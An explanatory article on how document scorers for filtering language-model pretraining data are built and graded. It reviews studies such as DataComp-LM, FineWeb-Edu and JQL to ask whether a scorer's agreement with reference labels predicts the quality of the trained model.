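# Does a more accurate document scorer produce a better pretrained language model?

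## How document scorers are built and the two ways to grade them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the network and adjusts it so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. Nobody can read that much text, so developers choose it by machine, mainly with document scorers. A document scorer is a model or rule that gives each document a number, which developers use to decide whether, or how often, to include the document in the training data.

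Developers have many scorers to choose from. The obvious way to choose is to check which one agrees best with trusted judgments about good and bad documents. Published experiments disagree on whether that scorer also picks the text that makes the best language model.

### Why developers filter web text

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) estimate that it held about 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. A lot of this is junk such as navigation menus, cookie notices, gibberish and keyword lists for search engines. Training on such text can harm a model, and Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The FineWeb Datasets* that this may be because people seldom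 use models for anything like it. Filtering it out also saves computing time. But a developer who filters out too much runs short of text and has to repeat what is left, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions whether filtering is needed at all once the model is large enough and trains for long enough.

A developer selects training documents from a large collection called the pool. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, assembled a pool of 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. In the simplest procedure, the developer scores every document in the pool and trains the model on those that score above a cutoff. The share of documents kept is the retention rate, so a rate of 10% would reduce a pool of 200 billion documents to 20 billion.

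Albalak and colleagues divide any such method into a utility function (the scorer), which maps a document to a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision. Developers with the same scorer can end up with quite different training data, depending on the selection mechanism. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI compared each score with a random draw instead of a fixed cutoff, so it kept some low-scoring documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes sorting English web text into twenty quality tiers, dropping the bottom eleven, and repeating the best of the rest about twice. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes an open-source pipeline that sorts documents into 200 buckets, by forty topics and five bands of quality. The developers then use about a thousand small training runs to work out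 how often to sample from each bucket.

### Where the labels come from

Developers want to know a document's usefulness, meaning how much it contributes to the quality of the trained model. They cannot observe this individually for billions of documents, so they use reference labels, which are judgments used to train or test a scorer.

Some labels come from people who read pages and mark them good or bad. This is slow, so the labeled sets tend to be small. Reflection's developers picked the pages in their set by hand to catch particular failures, such as a low score for a well-written page on a taboo subject.

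A language model can produce far more labels. The developer writes a prompt that describes a good document and asks the model for a rating or a yes-or-no verdict. Penedo and colleagues, for example, collected 0-to-5 ratings of educational value for 460,000 web pages. The labels then reflect the model's biases and any omissions in the prompt.

The easiest way to label documents is by source, without reading them. The developer labels everything from a source presumed good, such as Wikipedia or a collection of books, as positive and a random sample of web pages as negative. The good source is too small and too uniform to train the language model on by itself. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes using the small trusted set for the quality signal and the large corpus for coverage.

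Labels of this last kind can be misleading, because a random sample of the web contains some excellent pages and all of them are labeled "negative". A scorer that gives such a page a high score is counted as wrong, even though it did what its developer wanted. Perfect agreement with these labels would mean only that the scorer can always tell Wikipedia from the rest of the web.

The word "quality" can similarly obscure the difference between what a classifier predicts and how the trained model performs. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines the word more carefully than most papers do, as a classifier's predicted usefulness, which is "itself only a proxy for downstream benchmark performance".

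### What a scorer looks like inside

The oldest scorers are hand-written rules. Albalak and colleagues list several, including one that discards any page with fewer than five sentences and another that discards documents under 50 words or over 100,000. These rules are fast, but they measure only surface features of a text.

A word-count classifier such as fastText scores a document by combining learned weights for its words and short word sequences, and the score barely depends on how the sentences fit together. An embedding-based scorer first uses a network to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. A small network or regression then maps that list to a score. A prompted language model is given the whole document and a question about its quality, and its answer is the score.

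The prompted model can take the most into account, but it requires by far the most computation, too much for a pool of billions of pages. The usual solution is to prompt a large model on a sample and train a small one to copy its answers, which *TBDFiltering* (2026) calls student-teacher quality filtering. The small model is typically about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) says the reason is to limit computation. To save computation, *TBDFiltering* instead proposes grouping documents by their embeddings, estimating the quality of each group, and keeping every document in the good groups.

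Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, follows the same pattern. Liang gives a large language model a written specification of useful training text, and the model either rewrites a raw web page to fit or discards it. To make this practical for the whole web, Liang then trains a chain of small models, including fastText, to imitate the large one.

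### Grading a scorer against labels

Held-out accuracy is how well a scorer reproduces reference labels on documents not used in its training. The term covers several metrics, which can give conflicting results. For example, suppose a scorer gives three good documents the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three bad ones 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the developer keeps the documents at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all decisions that are right, here four of six. Precision is the share of the kept documents that are good, two of three. Recall is the share of the good documents that the developer keeps, also two of three. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays close to the worse of the two. (In a filter for dangerous text the "positive" documents are the dangerous ones, and precision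 and recall refer to those.) Moving the cutoff changes every one of these figures:

| Cutoff | Documents kept | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Plain accuracy is also misleading when one class is rare. If only 1% of cases are positive, a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate but useless, as Google points out in its machine-learning course. Good web pages are a minority in most pools, and dangerous ones are a tiny minority, so researchers mostly report F1 or ROC-AUC instead.

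ROC-AUC needs no cutoff. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that a scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The toy case has nine pairs of one good and one bad document. The good document at 0.9 ranks above all three bad ones. The good documents at 0.6 and 0.3 each rank above two bad ones but below the one at 0.7. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives an ROC-AUC of 0.78. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect scorer 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing all six by a hundred would not change the result.

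The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every possible cutoff, the curve plots recall against the share of bad documents that pass it. The area under the curve equals the pair probability.

When labels are finer than good and bad, such as a scale from 0 to 5 or a full ranking, researchers use a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. Spearman's version is 1 when the orderings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Reflection's developers used it to compare scorers with a reference ranking of roughly a hundred documents, which a strong language model had produced by judging them in pairs. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining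 Data Selection* (2026) uses a rank correlation to compare scorers with each other. This comparison involves no labels, so a high correlation shows only that the scorers rank documents similarly, whether well or badly.

### Grading a scorer by training on its choices

The direct test is a data ablation. The researcher trains several language models with the same architecture, training recipe and number of tokens, changes only the data, and compares the results. If each dataset comes from a different scorer and everything else about the selection stays fixed, any difference beyond chance is due to the scorers.

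Two training runs on random samples of the same dataset produce slightly different models. To reduce the effect of chance, Penedo and colleagues trained two models for every version of their data, using a different random sample and starting point for each, and averaged the scores.

A trained model's quality, called downstream quality, can be measured in two ways. The first is its score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Li and colleagues use 53. Small models do little better than guessing on many benchmarks, so Penedo and colleagues kept only those on which their models beat chance, improved fairly steadily during training, and varied little between runs. The second measure is loss on held-out text, meaning documents outside the training data. Loss is lower, and therefore better, when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. It gives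 a smoother signal than benchmark scores, but it depends on which text the researcher holds out.

When the token count is fixed, a strict scorer or a low retention rate may not leave enough text to fill the run, so the researcher has to repeat documents. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* trains a billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens in each run and shows it each token at most twice, except in Arabic. There was so little Arabic text that the researchers repeated the filtered text ten times at a retention rate of 10% and five times at 20%, so comparing those two rates partly means comparing amounts of repetition. When Reflection's developers compare scorers, they avoid this problem by giving every scorer the same schedule of repeats, so that only the order of the documents differs.

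Grading a scorer by training a language model takes far more compute than checking it against labels. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia data-center chip, to score 15 trillion tokens with a small regression on embeddings. At that speed, one chip could score 50,000 held-out pages of 1,200 tokens each in about a minute and a half. Li and colleagues estimate that a single training run takes 26 H100 hours for a model with 412 million parameters, 240 hours for 1.4 billion and 3,700 hours for 6.9 billion. The 240-hour run uses about ten thousand times as much compute as the check against labels, and it grades only one scorer. The labels also have to be produced, but a developer can reuse them for every new scorer.

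Held-out accuracy is appealing because, if it predicted the results of data ablations, a developer could compare a hundred finished scorers in an afternoon and train a language model only on the documents the most accurate one selected. The *Beam Model Technical Report* more cautiously treats data ablations as the primary test and uses ROC-AUC and rank correlation, which take less compute, as supporting evidence.

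### The question, stated precisely

Researchers can grade document scorers by their held-out accuracy or by the downstream quality of the models trained on the data they select. To test whether the first ranking predicts the second, researchers can rank several scorers both ways, training one model on each scorer's selection from the same pool at the same retention rate.

Whether a more accurate scorer produces a better model is a narrower question than whether filtering works. An experiment in which one accurate scorer's data beats unfiltered data supports filtering, but it can't show how a more or less accurate scorer would have done. A high F1 for a single scorer doesn't help answer the question either, until someone trains models on the documents that competing scorers select.

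Studies that compare several scorers often summarize the result with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, or with R². Pearson's r ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line. It is positive if the line rises and negative if it falls. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals r squared, so an r of 0.8 gives an R² of 0.64.

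Both numbers can be misleading when there are few scorers. Suppose four scorers rank A, B, C, D by held-out accuracy, and the models trained on their selections rank A, C, B, D. Spearman's correlation is 0.8, but with only four scorers this is weak support for choosing them by accuracy. Four of the 24 possible orders agree with A, B, C, D at least this well, so two unrelated rankings would look this similar one time in six.

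## Experiments in which agreement with labels did not predict the better model

The best-known evidence against choosing a scorer by its accuracy comes from *DataComp-LM*. Li and colleagues trained language models on data selected by many filters, then checked whether the filters that agreed more with people's judgments of individual web pages produced better models. They found no clear relationship and concluded that human judgments have "only limited value" for identifying good training data, which is a broader conclusion than the experiment supports.

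### How different kinds of filter compared

Li and colleagues started with web text that they had already cleaned with hand-written rules and deduplicated. They filtered this text further in seven different ways and trained a separate 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens from each filtered set.

Of the seven filters, PageRank filtering favors pages from websites that many other sites link to, and semantic deduplication drops documents whose embeddings are close to those of others. Neither assesses the writing itself. Two more use a small language model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Perplexity filtering keeps the documents whose words this model predicts well, and the "top-k" filter keeps those whose words tend to be among its top predictions. AskLLM gives a language model, here Mistral-7B-Instruct, up to 1,024 tokens of each document and a prompt asking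 whether the text is suitable for pretraining. The score is the probability of a "yes". The last two filters are classifiers trained to distinguish chosen good examples from random web pages. One uses embeddings, and the other is a fastText word-count model.

To grade the trained models, Li and colleagues used a benchmark average that they call CORE. It covers 22 of their 53 tasks, among them school science exams, quiz-show questions and reading comprehension, which they picked because the scores are fairly stable even for small models. CORE only gives credit for doing better than chance. For each task,

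centered accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

so a model that guesses gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. A model that answers 55% of four-choice questions correctly gets (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, or 40%. CORE is the average over the 22 tasks.

| Filter | CORE (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond rules and deduplication | 27.5 |
| PageRank, top 20% | 26.1 |
| Semantic deduplication | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
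| AskLLM | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 |
| Top-k | 29.2 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

The simple fastText classifier came first, while AskLLM, which takes far more computing time, gained only about a point over no filter. The filters kept different shares of the pool (semantic deduplication discarded only a quarter of it), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scorer. But Li and colleagues had now measured how useful each filter was for training, so they could test whether people would have ranked the filters the same way.

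### What people thought of the pages

For the human study, Li and colleagues randomly sampled 499 documents from their pool after applying the rules and removing duplicates, but before applying any quality filter. Sixteen English-speaking AI graduate students and professors volunteered to mark documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people judged each document, and the majority vote became its reference label.

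The annotators had to consider whether a page would help with the benchmark tasks, which they could look up, and whether it would help with open-ended requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish. They also had to consider whether it contained anything a model should not produce, such as personal information or vulgar language. Li and colleagues gave a recipe for five-spice noodles and an article on the pros and cons of travel guides as examples of good pages, and a page of dial-in details for a prayer line as an example of a bad one.

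Pairs of annotators agreed on 71% of documents on average, and all three annotators agreed on 281 of the 499. Two people who each labeled half the pages good at random would agree 50% of the time, so even experts had quite different ideas of what a useful page looks like.

Li and colleagues then used ROC-AUC to measure how well each filter's scores separated the good pages from the bad ones, and compared this with the CORE score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the pages that filter selected. Each filter kept roughly the top 15% of the same pool, and the training settings were identical, so this comparison is much closer to the ideal experiment than the one in the table.

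Among the fastText filters, the two that produced the best and worst models agreed with human labels about equally well, with a ROC-AUC near 0.73. AskLLM agreed much better, at about 0.82. But the model trained on AskLLM's selection scored only about 28.5% on CORE, while several fastText filters produced models that scored more than 31%.

Results on individual benchmarks were similar. Models whose filter agreed more with the annotators did somewhat better on StrategyQA, which asks questions that take several unstated steps of reasoning, and somewhat worse on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a given passage. (StrategyQA is among the 53 tasks but not in CORE.) R² was below 0.3 in both cases, and Li and colleagues saw no relationship for most other tasks. This did not change when they used only the 281 documents with a unanimous label, so disagreement among the annotators probably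 does not explain it. Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose text that is too uniform, but they did not test this.

### How much the human study can establish

This study compared scorers that agree with people to different degrees, which is the right test for a developer choosing between scorers. It doesn't show what would happen if people read the whole pool and chose the training documents themselves. No model in the study was trained on documents that people had chosen. The 499 documents contain well under a million tokens, and each training run needed 28.8 billion.

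The sample of 499 documents is large enough to show that AskLLM agreed better with these annotators. If about half of the documents were good, the standard error of an ROC-AUC near 0.73 is about 0.02 by the usual approximation, and AskLLM's lead of 0.09 is about three times the standard error of the difference. If only a fifth were good, the lead would still be more than twice the standard error.

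The comparison among fastText filters is much weaker. With a sample of only 499 documents, two filters whose true ROC-AUCs differed by 0.03 could easily score the same or come out in the wrong order. The best and worst filters agreed equally well with people only in the sense that any difference was too small to detect. ROC-AUC also counts every pair of documents, including pairs that both filters would discard. At a retention rate of 15%, the model would train on only the top-scoring documents, about 75 of the 499, and two filters with the same ROC-AUC can differ a good deal in which documents they rank that high.

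The comparison also included only about ten filters. With ten, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.63 and +0.63. An R² just below 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 in either direction, which would be quite useful to a developer if it were real, but ten points are too few to distinguish it from no correlation. The opposite slopes for StrategyQA and SQuAD are also hard to interpret, because with so few filters, some of the 53 tasks would slope upward and others downward by chance.

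CORE scores are noisy too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between runs. They describe a one-point difference in CORE between two deduplication methods as within the variance from sampling the data and training the model. Their final dataset scored 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7 in three separate comparisons at the 1.4-billion-parameter scale. AskLLM scored at least 2.5 points below the better fastText filters, a gap larger than this spread and so probably real. Repeating the runs could well change the order of AskLLM, perplexity filtering and top-k in the table above. All the models in the human study were the same size, although Li and colleagues found elsewhere that datasets rank much the same at larger sizes.

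The most important qualification is that the annotators judged documents partly by criteria that CORE doesn't measure. Li and colleagues prompted AskLLM with nearly the same criteria that they gave to people, so a capable language model would be expected to agree with them. The criteria cover useful facts, "open-ended tasks such as writing letters, poems, emails" and harmful content. But CORE has no task about cooking or writing letters, and it doesn't penalize a model for having been trained on vulgar language. If an annotator and AskLLM both rejected an informative page because it contained someone's phone number, they would be following their instructions correctly but making the wrong choice for improving the CORE score.

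This still does not justify choosing scorers by their accuracy. If anything, it shows how that approach can fail, because AskLLM reproduced a set of labels well but the labels were a poor guide to usefulness for CORE. It remains untested whether a scorer selects text better when only its accuracy on a *fixed* set of labels improves. Comparing AskLLM with fastText cannot answer this because they differ in too many other ways. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that agreement with human judgments need not predict how efficiently a model trains.

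### Changing the labels

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that better isolates the effect of the labels. They trained several fastText classifiers, each on about 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 random web pages, and varied only the source of the positive examples. For each classifier, they then trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from the top-scoring 10% of the pool.

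| Positive examples | CORE (%) |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 34.7 |

The winning examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum on Reddit, where users ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues paired each forum question with its highest-rated answer. The second row approximates the mixture that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

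The spread of 6.3 points is much larger than the gains from other changes to the classifier. Letting it use pairs of adjacent words as well as single words added 1.0 point, and keeping the top 10% of documents instead of the top 20% added 2.3. A model of the same size, trained with the same settings but without a classifier, scored 38.3, so by this measure the three conventional choices of positive example were all worse than using no classifier.

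Selecting text with the Wikipedia classifier produced a model 5.3 points worse than the one trained on text chosen for its resemblance to instructions and explanations. Li and colleagues do not report how well each classifier could recognize its own positive examples, but even a perfect score for the Wikipedia classifier would not change this result. A developer can't use held-out accuracy to choose between these classifiers, because each has a different test.

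The winning classifier also doesn't measure quality in the everyday sense well. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier with the same positive sources and examined the pages with the most extreme scores. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. A person would mark many of those pages as good, which may be one reason why fastText filters agreed only moderately with the annotators. Because this error recurs across a whole kind of document, it can affect the trained model more than the same number of scattered mistakes.

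Later work supports the idea that the labels matter, though the same classifier does not always perform best. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), researchers trained French models on filtered text. A classifier that used Li and colleagues' labels improved the results, while one that used ratings of educational value did no better than the unfiltered baseline. They note that educational value may be harder to predict from the embeddings they used, in which case the second classifier suffered partly from low accuracy. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the instruction-and-explanation classifier came second, with an average benchmark score of 51.4%, against 53.8% for BETR, a method that favors documents resembling benchmark questions.

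In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, an Arabic project, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) trained three fastText classifiers on different mixtures of good and bad sources. On 52 pages that people had labeled, the classifiers had F1 scores of 14%, 50% and 91%. Because the scores differed so much, training a language model on each classifier's selection would have been an ideal test of whether agreement with people predicts model quality. However, AlOtaibi and colleagues trained a language model only on the selection of the highest-scoring classifier.

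They compared the fastText filter with a classifier of educational value, which had learned from a language model's ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. This second classifier had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the separate classes) of 0.48. The resulting models, with 1.2 billion parameters, averaged 34.3% on ten benchmarks for the fastText filter and 34.7% for the educational classifier. The two F1 scores refer to different labels and different numbers of classes, so we can't use them to tell which scorer is more accurate. The gap of 0.4 points between the models is also about as large as the standard deviation that AlOtaibi and colleagues found when they trained three models on samples of the same data.

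### An earlier result from image filtering

The idea that a good filter need not be good at other tasks goes back to work on images. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023), which shares the authors Fang, Schmidt, Shankar and Toshev with *DataComp-LM*, studied filters for web data that pair an image with a caption. The filters were based on CLIP, a type of model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers and learns to make the lists similar when a text describes an image. A simple filter of this kind runs each image and its caption through CLIP and keeps the pair if the two lists are similar enough.

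CLIP models can also classify photographs by finding which category name best fits the picture. Researchers usually report the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs. As newer CLIP models became more accurate on ImageNet, they seemed like natural replacements for OpenAI's original model as filters. One might even have hoped that each better model could select the data for the next.

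Fang and colleagues used a range of existing CLIP models to filter the same pool of 128 million image-text pairs. They trained a new CLIP model on each filter's selection and measured the new model's accuracy on ImageNet. A filter's own ImageNet accuracy did not correlate with that of the model trained on its selection. One filter performed 30% worse on ImageNet than OpenAI's model but selected equally good data.

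A second experiment suggests that a filter's usefulness depends on how clean its training data is. Fang and colleagues trained filters on sets of 10 million image-text pairs. The first set came from Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean dataset, and later sets replaced more and more of those pairs with unfiltered ones from the web. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell gradually as the share of unfiltered pairs rose, but even a small share made the data they selected only slightly better than the raw pool.

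A plausible explanation is that web images often come with unrelated captions, such as file names or advertising. A CLIP model trained on many such pairs can still learn to recognize dogs if enough dog photos have good captions, and ImageNet tests only this kind of recognition. But training on the bad pairs also raises the scores the model gives them, so a filter that uses those scores is less able to reject them.

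The result has limited bearing on label agreement because ImageNet accuracy measures how well the filter performs a different task. A filter could be mediocre on ImageNet and very accurate at spotting mismatched captions. The equivalent of held-out accuracy would be accuracy on image-text pairs that people had marked as good or bad training examples, which Fang and colleagues did not measure. Their finding is a reason not to choose a filter just because it is a more capable model in general.

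Fang and colleagues also found some contrary evidence, in which extra training on the target task did improve a filter. They took a filter trained on clean data and trained it further on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs. When the filters selected from a larger pool of 1.28 billion pairs, this further training raised the resulting model's score from 62.4% to 67.8% on ImageNet, and from 55.0% to 56.0% on the average of 38 tasks. Much of the gain was on ImageNet, presumably because the filter now preferred images like those in ImageNet. So teaching a filter a task can improve it, even though skill at that task may not predict the value of filters with very different training histories.

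Fang and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to optimize a filter directly for dataset quality, so they relied on "weak proxies" such as the match between image and text. *Filter Like You Test* instead trained a scorer with feedback from the tasks later used to evaluate the model, so that the scorer learned which examples helped. Its full method, which also combines the scores of several existing filters, reached 40.1% on ImageNet with the same pool of 128 million pairs, compared with 37.1% for the best filter from Fang and colleagues.

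### Five selectors for African languages

*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) reports the same kind of mismatch for text, in a very different setting. Ha Xuan and colleagues trained classifiers for news topics and for sentiment in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. They had 64 real examples for each of the eight combinations of task and language, and used a language model to write more. Five selection methods each picked 64 of these synthetic examples, and the researchers used a second language model to judge what share of the selected examples had the correct label. They then fine-tuned a small existing language model on the real and selected synthetic examples together and measured its macro F1 on the task.

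| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Macro F1 of trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CoSDA-V2 (their own, several checks) | 0.904 | 0.163 |
| AlpaGasus-style (highest judged quality) | 0.890 | 0.202 |
| DEITA-style (quality, complexity, diversity) | 0.869 | 0.128 |
| CoSDA-EQ (reject bad examples, then pick at random) | 0.836 | 0.133 |
| First 64 examples, no selection | 0.767 | 0.167 |

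The method with the cleanest labels came third, and taking the first 64 examples without looking at them came second. The ranks in the two columns differ by 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, so Σd² is 18 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 18 / (5 × 24) = 0.10.

Five points can't support much of a conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.10 would occur almost half the time, and only a correlation of 0.9 or more would occur less than one time in twenty. Ha Xuan and colleagues recognize this and put more weight on the correlations within each of the eight combinations, which average 0.04. But these range from strongly negative to +0.90, and each again rests on five methods and a single training run.

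Three of the eight combinations carry almost no information, because the classifier failed in nearly the same way whichever examples it received. Without those three, the correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Ha Xuan and colleagues describe the mismatch between label quality and results as stronger in this subset, since AlpaGasus extends its lead over CoSDA-V2. However, the higher correlation means that the label score predicts the ranking better in this subset. The choice of score also matters, because AlpaGasus had the best rating for overall quality, by a small margin, and also the best classifier.

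This setting is very different from pretraining. Each classifier was trained on 128 examples, so a few unusual ones could change the result, whereas a pretraining run uses many millions of documents. The labels being checked were also answers to a task, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, rather than ratings of whether a text is worth reading. Ha Xuan and colleagues conjecture that filtered pretraining data could show the same gap, but they did not test this.

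## Scorers trained to copy a language model's ratings

Li and colleagues compared filters that differed in many ways at once, including what their labels meant. When a developer trains a small scorer to copy a large language model's ratings, held-out accuracy measures how closely the scorer matches those ratings on new pages. The developer can raise that accuracy with more labels or a better embedding network, without changing what the labels mean. This makes it easier to test whether accuracy itself improves the selected data, although few researchers have run the experiment.

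### The FineWeb-Edu pipeline

The best-known scorer of this kind comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Penedo and colleagues there cleaned and deduplicated 15 trillion tokens of English web text to make the FineWeb dataset. They then used the scorer to filter FineWeb for educational value, producing FineWeb-Edu.

Penedo and colleagues first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot. They used an additive scale, on which the model considers one criterion at a time and adds up points to a total between 0 and 5. This worked better than asking for a single overall rating. To avoid favoring highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts, they instructed the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge.

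Next they trained a small scorer on 410,000 of the rated pages. It was a linear regression on embeddings from an existing network, which they left unchanged. They made 20 passes over the ratings and kept the checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) with the highest F1 on the other 50,000 pages. They then scored all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number, and discarded every page below 3. This removed 92% of the data and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

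The Hugging Face team chose the cutoff of 3 by training models on 8 billion tokens at each of several cutoffs, as described in *FineWeb*, their longer online account. A cutoff of 3 was the best compromise, because higher cutoffs raised scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense.

In the main test, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the model's lead over chance grew from 8 points to 12. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. With Matrix, the next-best public dataset on MMLU, it took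 about 300 billion tokens to match that score.

### How closely the scorer copied Llama

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% at the cutoff of 3. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the model card (public description) released with the scorer, compares the scorer's rounded scores with Llama's ratings on 46,867 held-out pages. The last column below, calculated from the card's counts, gives the share of pages at each rating that pass the cutoff.

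| Llama's rating | Pages | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kept at cutoff 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 7% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 55% |
| 4 | 807 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 87% |
| 5 | 125 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% |

The scorer matches Llama's exact rating on 71% of pages and comes within one point on 99%. It almost never gives a 5, even to pages that Llama rated 5, where it did so for only one of 125. This hardly affects selection, because 107 of those pages still scored at least 3, the cutoff, and were kept. Errors near the cutoff affect selection more, because the scorer discards nearly half of the pages that Llama rated 3.

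The published figure of 82% is probably the average of two F1 scores, one for educational pages and one for discarded pages. The scorer kept 3,513 pages, and Llama had rated 2,679 of them 3 or higher, so precision was 76%. Llama gave 4,339 pages such a rating in all, so recall was 62%. The F1 for educational pages is therefore 68%. The F1 for discarded pages is 97%, and the average of the two is 83%. A scorer that discarded every page would still average 48%.

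About a quarter of the pages the scorer kept had Llama ratings below the cutoff, and it discarded more than a third of the pages that met the cutoff. The benchmark gains were still large, so a scorer can be very useful without copying the ratings precisely. One likely reason is that most of the mistakes were mild. Of the 834 pages wrongly kept, 764 had a rating of 2. The pool was also so large that, even after the wrongful discards, the remaining text was nearly four times what the 350-billion-token run needed.

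### What the FineWeb team did not test

In the FineWeb paper, which is often cited in discussions of whether a scorer's accuracy matters, Penedo and colleagues compared one classifier's selection with unfiltered FineWeb and tested several cutoffs for that classifier. They did not train language models on data chosen by classifiers of differing accuracy. They chose the checkpoint with the best F1 without testing whether one with a lower F1 would have selected worse data.

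According to Hugging Face, they also tried two versions of Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and a jury that combined both with Llama, but Llama alone "gave the most reliable results". The account does not define "reliable" or report any language models trained on the pages that the other raters preferred.

The test of different cutoffs is more informative. By the model card's counts, Llama gave a rating of 3 or more to 98% of the pages that score at least 4, compared with 76% of the pages that score at least 3. A stricter cutoff therefore gives a purer selection by Llama's standard, but the models trained on that selection did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. Only 1% of pages score 4 or more, so the loss of variety may have caused the lower results, and this test doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy either. It does show that having fewer labeling errors among the kept pages doesn't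 guarantee a better model on every test.

### Shifted ratings that still rank well

F1 can also be low for a good rater. Suppose people rate four pages 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a language model rates the same pages 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model's ratings never match people's, so its F1 is 0 for every rating. But it puts the pages in the same order as people do, so Spearman's correlation is 1. A developer who keeps the best quarter of the pages would choose the same page from either set of ratings.

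The JQL project (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025, *Judging Quality Across Languages*) aimed to extend FineWeb-Edu's approach to 35 European languages. The researchers took 511 English pages that Llama had rated, with about equal numbers at each level except the top one, which had only 11 pages available. Three trained annotators rated each page using the same instructions, and at least two of them agreed on 78.5% of pages. The researchers then translated the pages and asked a dozen language models to rate them in every language.

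Google's Gemma-3-27B had one of the worst F1 scores but the strongest rank correlation with human ratings. Ali and colleagues found that its ratings tended to be one point too high, especially for pages in the middle of the scale. They used rank correlation as their main measure from the start because F1 counts a rating that is off by four points as no worse than one off by one, and it penalizes a harmless shift of the whole scale.

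The shift is harmless only if the developer adjusts the cutoff. Llama rated 9% of the FineWeb-Edu test pages 3 or higher. If another model rated every page one point higher, 31% would pass the same cutoff, most of them pages that Llama rated 2. Ali and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed cutoff with a percentile, so each scorer keeps a set share of the pages, such as its top 30%.

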